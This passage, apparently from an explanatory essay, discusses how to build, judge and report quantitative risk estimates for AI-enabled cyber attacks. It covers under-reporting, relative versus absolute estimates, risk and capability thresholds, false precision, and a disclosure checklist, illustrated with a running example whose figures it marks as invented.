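| Defences improved | Defenders prevented 89% of the predicted damage | Counts of failed attacks |
| Victims reported less | The share of losses that victims report fell by 89% | Insurance claims; confidential surveys |
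| The increase comes from rare disasters | A 10% annual chance of an attack costing an extra 9 billion dollars | The model's distribution for a single year |

SaferAI's cyber models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system, so low use is the first explanation to check. Firms do hide attacks to protect their reputations, but under-reporting at a constant rate would not hide the increase. If firms reported half their losses in both years, the recorded total would still rise tenfold. The increase could be hidden only if firms reported a smaller share of their losses in the second year, or if losses took a long time to appear in the records.

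Criminals may also change their methods, so the records no longer cover the same crime. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A count of attacks that do both could fall even if the group remained just as active.

Several moderate explanations could together account for the gap. If the AI system's users had caused 30 percent of the baseline damage, the expected rise would be 3.7-fold instead of tenfold. Defences that prevented half the damage would reduce it to 1.85-fold, and a 40 percent fall in reporting would then leave a recorded rise of 11 percent. A modeller who wants to defend the model can nearly always find such a combination afterwards, so the analyst should decide in advance which data would support each explanation. If use of the system is widespread,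 failed attacks haven't increased and reporting is steady, she should reject the tenfold estimate and look for the node that caused the error.

The possibility of rare disasters needs separate treatment because it affects how strongly a year with no rise in damage counts against the model. If the predicted increase comes from thousands of small attacks, one flat year is strong evidence against the model. If it comes from a 10 percent chance each year of one enormous attack, about nine years in ten will look flat even when the model is right. A forecast of average damage doesn't distinguish these cases, so the analyst would also need the probability distribution of damage in a single year.

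### Uses that need only relative estimates

An unproven model can still be useful for comparisons, because an error that affects both options equally cancels out. Suppose the firm in the running example can afford only one of two hypothetical defences that cost the same. The first would halve the chance of access, and so halve the success rate per campaign. The second would halve the defenders' median containment time to 12 hours, which would cut the success rate by about a quarter. The first is better whether the mean success rate is 4.2 percent or a tenth of that.

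But whether either is worth buying depends on the rate. If halving the success rate costs 1.5 million dollars a year, as in the earlier example, it is worth doing at a rate of 4.2 percent. At a tenth of that rate, it would save only 210,000 dollars a year.

Choosing the next evaluation also mostly requires comparing options. A sensitivity analysis can show that the firm would learn more about its risk from better evidence on access than from more test runs, even if its estimate of total risk is poor.

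Relative estimates are reliable only if the estimates being compared share the same errors. SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts' but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. A ranking of defences based on their answers would therefore tend to favour those that make each attack less likely to succeed over those that deter attackers from trying. An analyst should check whether the ranking stays the same when she changes each doubtful input separately.

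Deciding whether to release an AI system usually requires absolute estimates, because the developer has to know whether the risk is above or below a limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyber models at this stage, and describe the results as illustrative rather than as forecasts. Their advice is sensible, given that human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total risk can differ more than tenfold.

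An absolute estimate needs to be more accurate the closer it is to the limit. In the running example, raising the mean of the transfer factor from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the annual chance from 36 to 64 percent. If the firm's limit were 5 percent, the firm could act without settling the transfer factor, because the whole range is above the limit. With a limit of 50 percent, the decision would depend on the transfer factor, which is a judgement that nobody has tested.

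### Risk limits and capability limits

The best-known explicit risk limit is in aviation, where a US rule requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that this limit is equivalent to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, which is too rare for a manufacturer to confirm by observing a single aircraft.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar system for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for release. But all five industries they reviewed, including aviation and nuclear power, also use deterministic requirements, which a design must meet in specified conditions regardless of how likely failure is. Developers can't yet give strong guarantees of that kind for AI systems whose internal workings they don't understand.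 An AI regulator who copied only aviation's numerical limit would rely on probabilities far more than aviation does.

Explicit limits also leave open who should choose them, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question rather than a statistical one. Most people at risk from AI-enabled attacks haven't chosen that risk, and the companies and governments that control it may be slow to respond to their objections.

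In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish between using a risk threshold directly in decisions and using it indirectly. In the indirect approach, the developer uses risk estimates to choose a capability threshold, then tests each new system against that threshold.

Suppose the limit in the running example is a 50 percent annual chance of at least one success. With 20 campaigns, that corresponds to a success rate of 3.4 percent per campaign. With the other inputs at their means, the AI system would reach the limit if it finished AISI's test in 48 percent of runs. This capability threshold would fall to 34 percent if the transfer factor were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and rise to 80 percent if it were 0.3. The transfer factor remains uncertain, but the developer can debate it before there is a finished product to release, and a cautious developer would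 choose the 34 percent threshold.

The indirect approach is the better choice for now because the developer can measure a capability before release and leave a margin for the weakness of the risk model. Its main danger is that people forget where the threshold came from. If the firm's defences deteriorate or the number of attacks doubles, the old capability threshold no longer corresponds to the same risk.

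A single scenario also covers only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues would first set a limit for a whole category, such as cyber attacks, and then work out the share that applies to each modelled scenario. If the category's limit is 1 billion dollars a year and the scenario represents a tenth of the damage, the scenario's limit is 100 million (all figures here are invented). If the model estimated damage of 250 million, safeguards would have to cut it by 60 percent. If the scenario represented a quarter of the damage, its limit would be 250 million and no safeguards would be required. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some breadth to make their scenarios detailed enough to estimate. The share assigned to each scenario would therefore be hard to justify.

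The EU's code of practice is closer to the indirect approach, since signatories must define their risk tiers by capability and can comply without calculating a numerical probability.

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found some numbers in developers' safety frameworks, but none were probabilities of harm. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one causing over 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. Meta referred to software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. In an early framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped that figure. A limit on severity becomes a risk limit only when the developer also states the highest probability it will accept for an event of that size.

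### The charge of false precision

Critics of numerical estimates worry that people will trust them too much. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. A figure such as 52 percent looks like a measurement, and someone who reads it in a summary can't tell that it depends on a transfer factor no one has measured.

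A numerical limit also gives a developer a reason to adjust the inputs. The running example's annual chance is 57 percent when calculated from the means alone. Lowering the transfer factor from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce it to 49 percent, just under a limit of 50 percent, and nobody could prove that 0.5 was the better estimate. This is a good reason to have independent experts choose or audit such inputs.

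The usual reply is that words hide the same uncertainty, as "serious possibility" did for Sherman Kent's colleagues. An analyst who calls the risk "moderate" has still made assumptions about access, capability and response times, but readers can't see them. Murray and colleagues add that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. Unlike with a verbal rating, a critic who thinks the transfer factor should be 0.2 can recalculate the result.

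The reply is right about the analysis but doesn't fully answer the worry about readers. Most people know that "moderate" is vague, while many will take 52 percent at face value. An analyst can reduce this problem by rounding the figure to "about half" and always giving its range. A developer who can't justify even a wide range should say so, since neither a word nor a number would help.

### What to publish with an estimate

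Readers can judge an estimate only if they know how the analyst produced it. A report on the running example would need at least these entries:

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The chance that at least one of 20 criminal campaigns in a year steals customer records from one firm, when all the attackers have the AI system |
| Source of each input | Test success: 6 of 10 runs by AISI. Access, transfer factor, attack and response times, and number of campaigns: invented |
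| Range | Mean 52%; 90% range 20–85%; 36–64% from varying the mean of the transfer factor alone |
| Disagreement | The three invented experts put access at 10, 20 and 30% |
| Dependence | All campaigns share the same unknown success rate; access and the transfer factor are independent |
| Date | Test result published in May 2026 |
| Conditions for revision | A new model version succeeds in at least 8 of 10 runs; attackers get in at least 10 times in 20 campaigns; six months pass (all invented) |

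The definition should also name the version of the AI system, because an earlier checkpoint finished the same test half as often. The entry on disagreement should give the experts' separate answers as well as any pooled range.

Dependence assumptions are easy to leave out because they don't appear as numbers in the list of inputs, but they can change the result. For example, using one success rate for the whole year gave a different result from using a new one for every campaign.

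Conditions for revision are most useful if the analyst sets them before new evidence arrives, so that she can't explain away an awkward result. They should cover the model's structure as well as its numbers. Jackson and colleagues, citing Flage and colleagues, say that both need regular review in such models. For example, if criminals switched from stealing customer records to threatening to shut down the firm's systems, the analyst would have to redraw the model, because new figures for the old nodes wouldn't help.
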